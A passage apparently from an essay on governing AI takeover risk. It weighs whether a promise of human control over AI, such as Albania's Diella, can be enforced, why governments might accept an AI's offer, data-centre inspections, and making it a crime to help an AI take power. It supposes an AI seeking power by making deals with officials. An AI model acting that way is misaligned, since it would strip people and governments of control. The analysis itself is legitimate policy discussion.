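A civil servant couldn't tell from a general promise which order to refuse, though. Albania's government could sign it and reasonably say that humans control Diella. Governments might also break the promise because they feared that a rival would accept an AI's offer first, which is the reason Shulman gives for accepting one. They would be more likely to keep it if they could inspect one another's data centres, but inspectors who relied on AI to analyse their findings would also need a way to check its analysis.

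A government could also make it a crime to help an AI take power, as Ukraine did with collaboration in 2022. That might deter an official who was unsure that the AI would last, but it would not deter one who was certain that no human court would ever try him.
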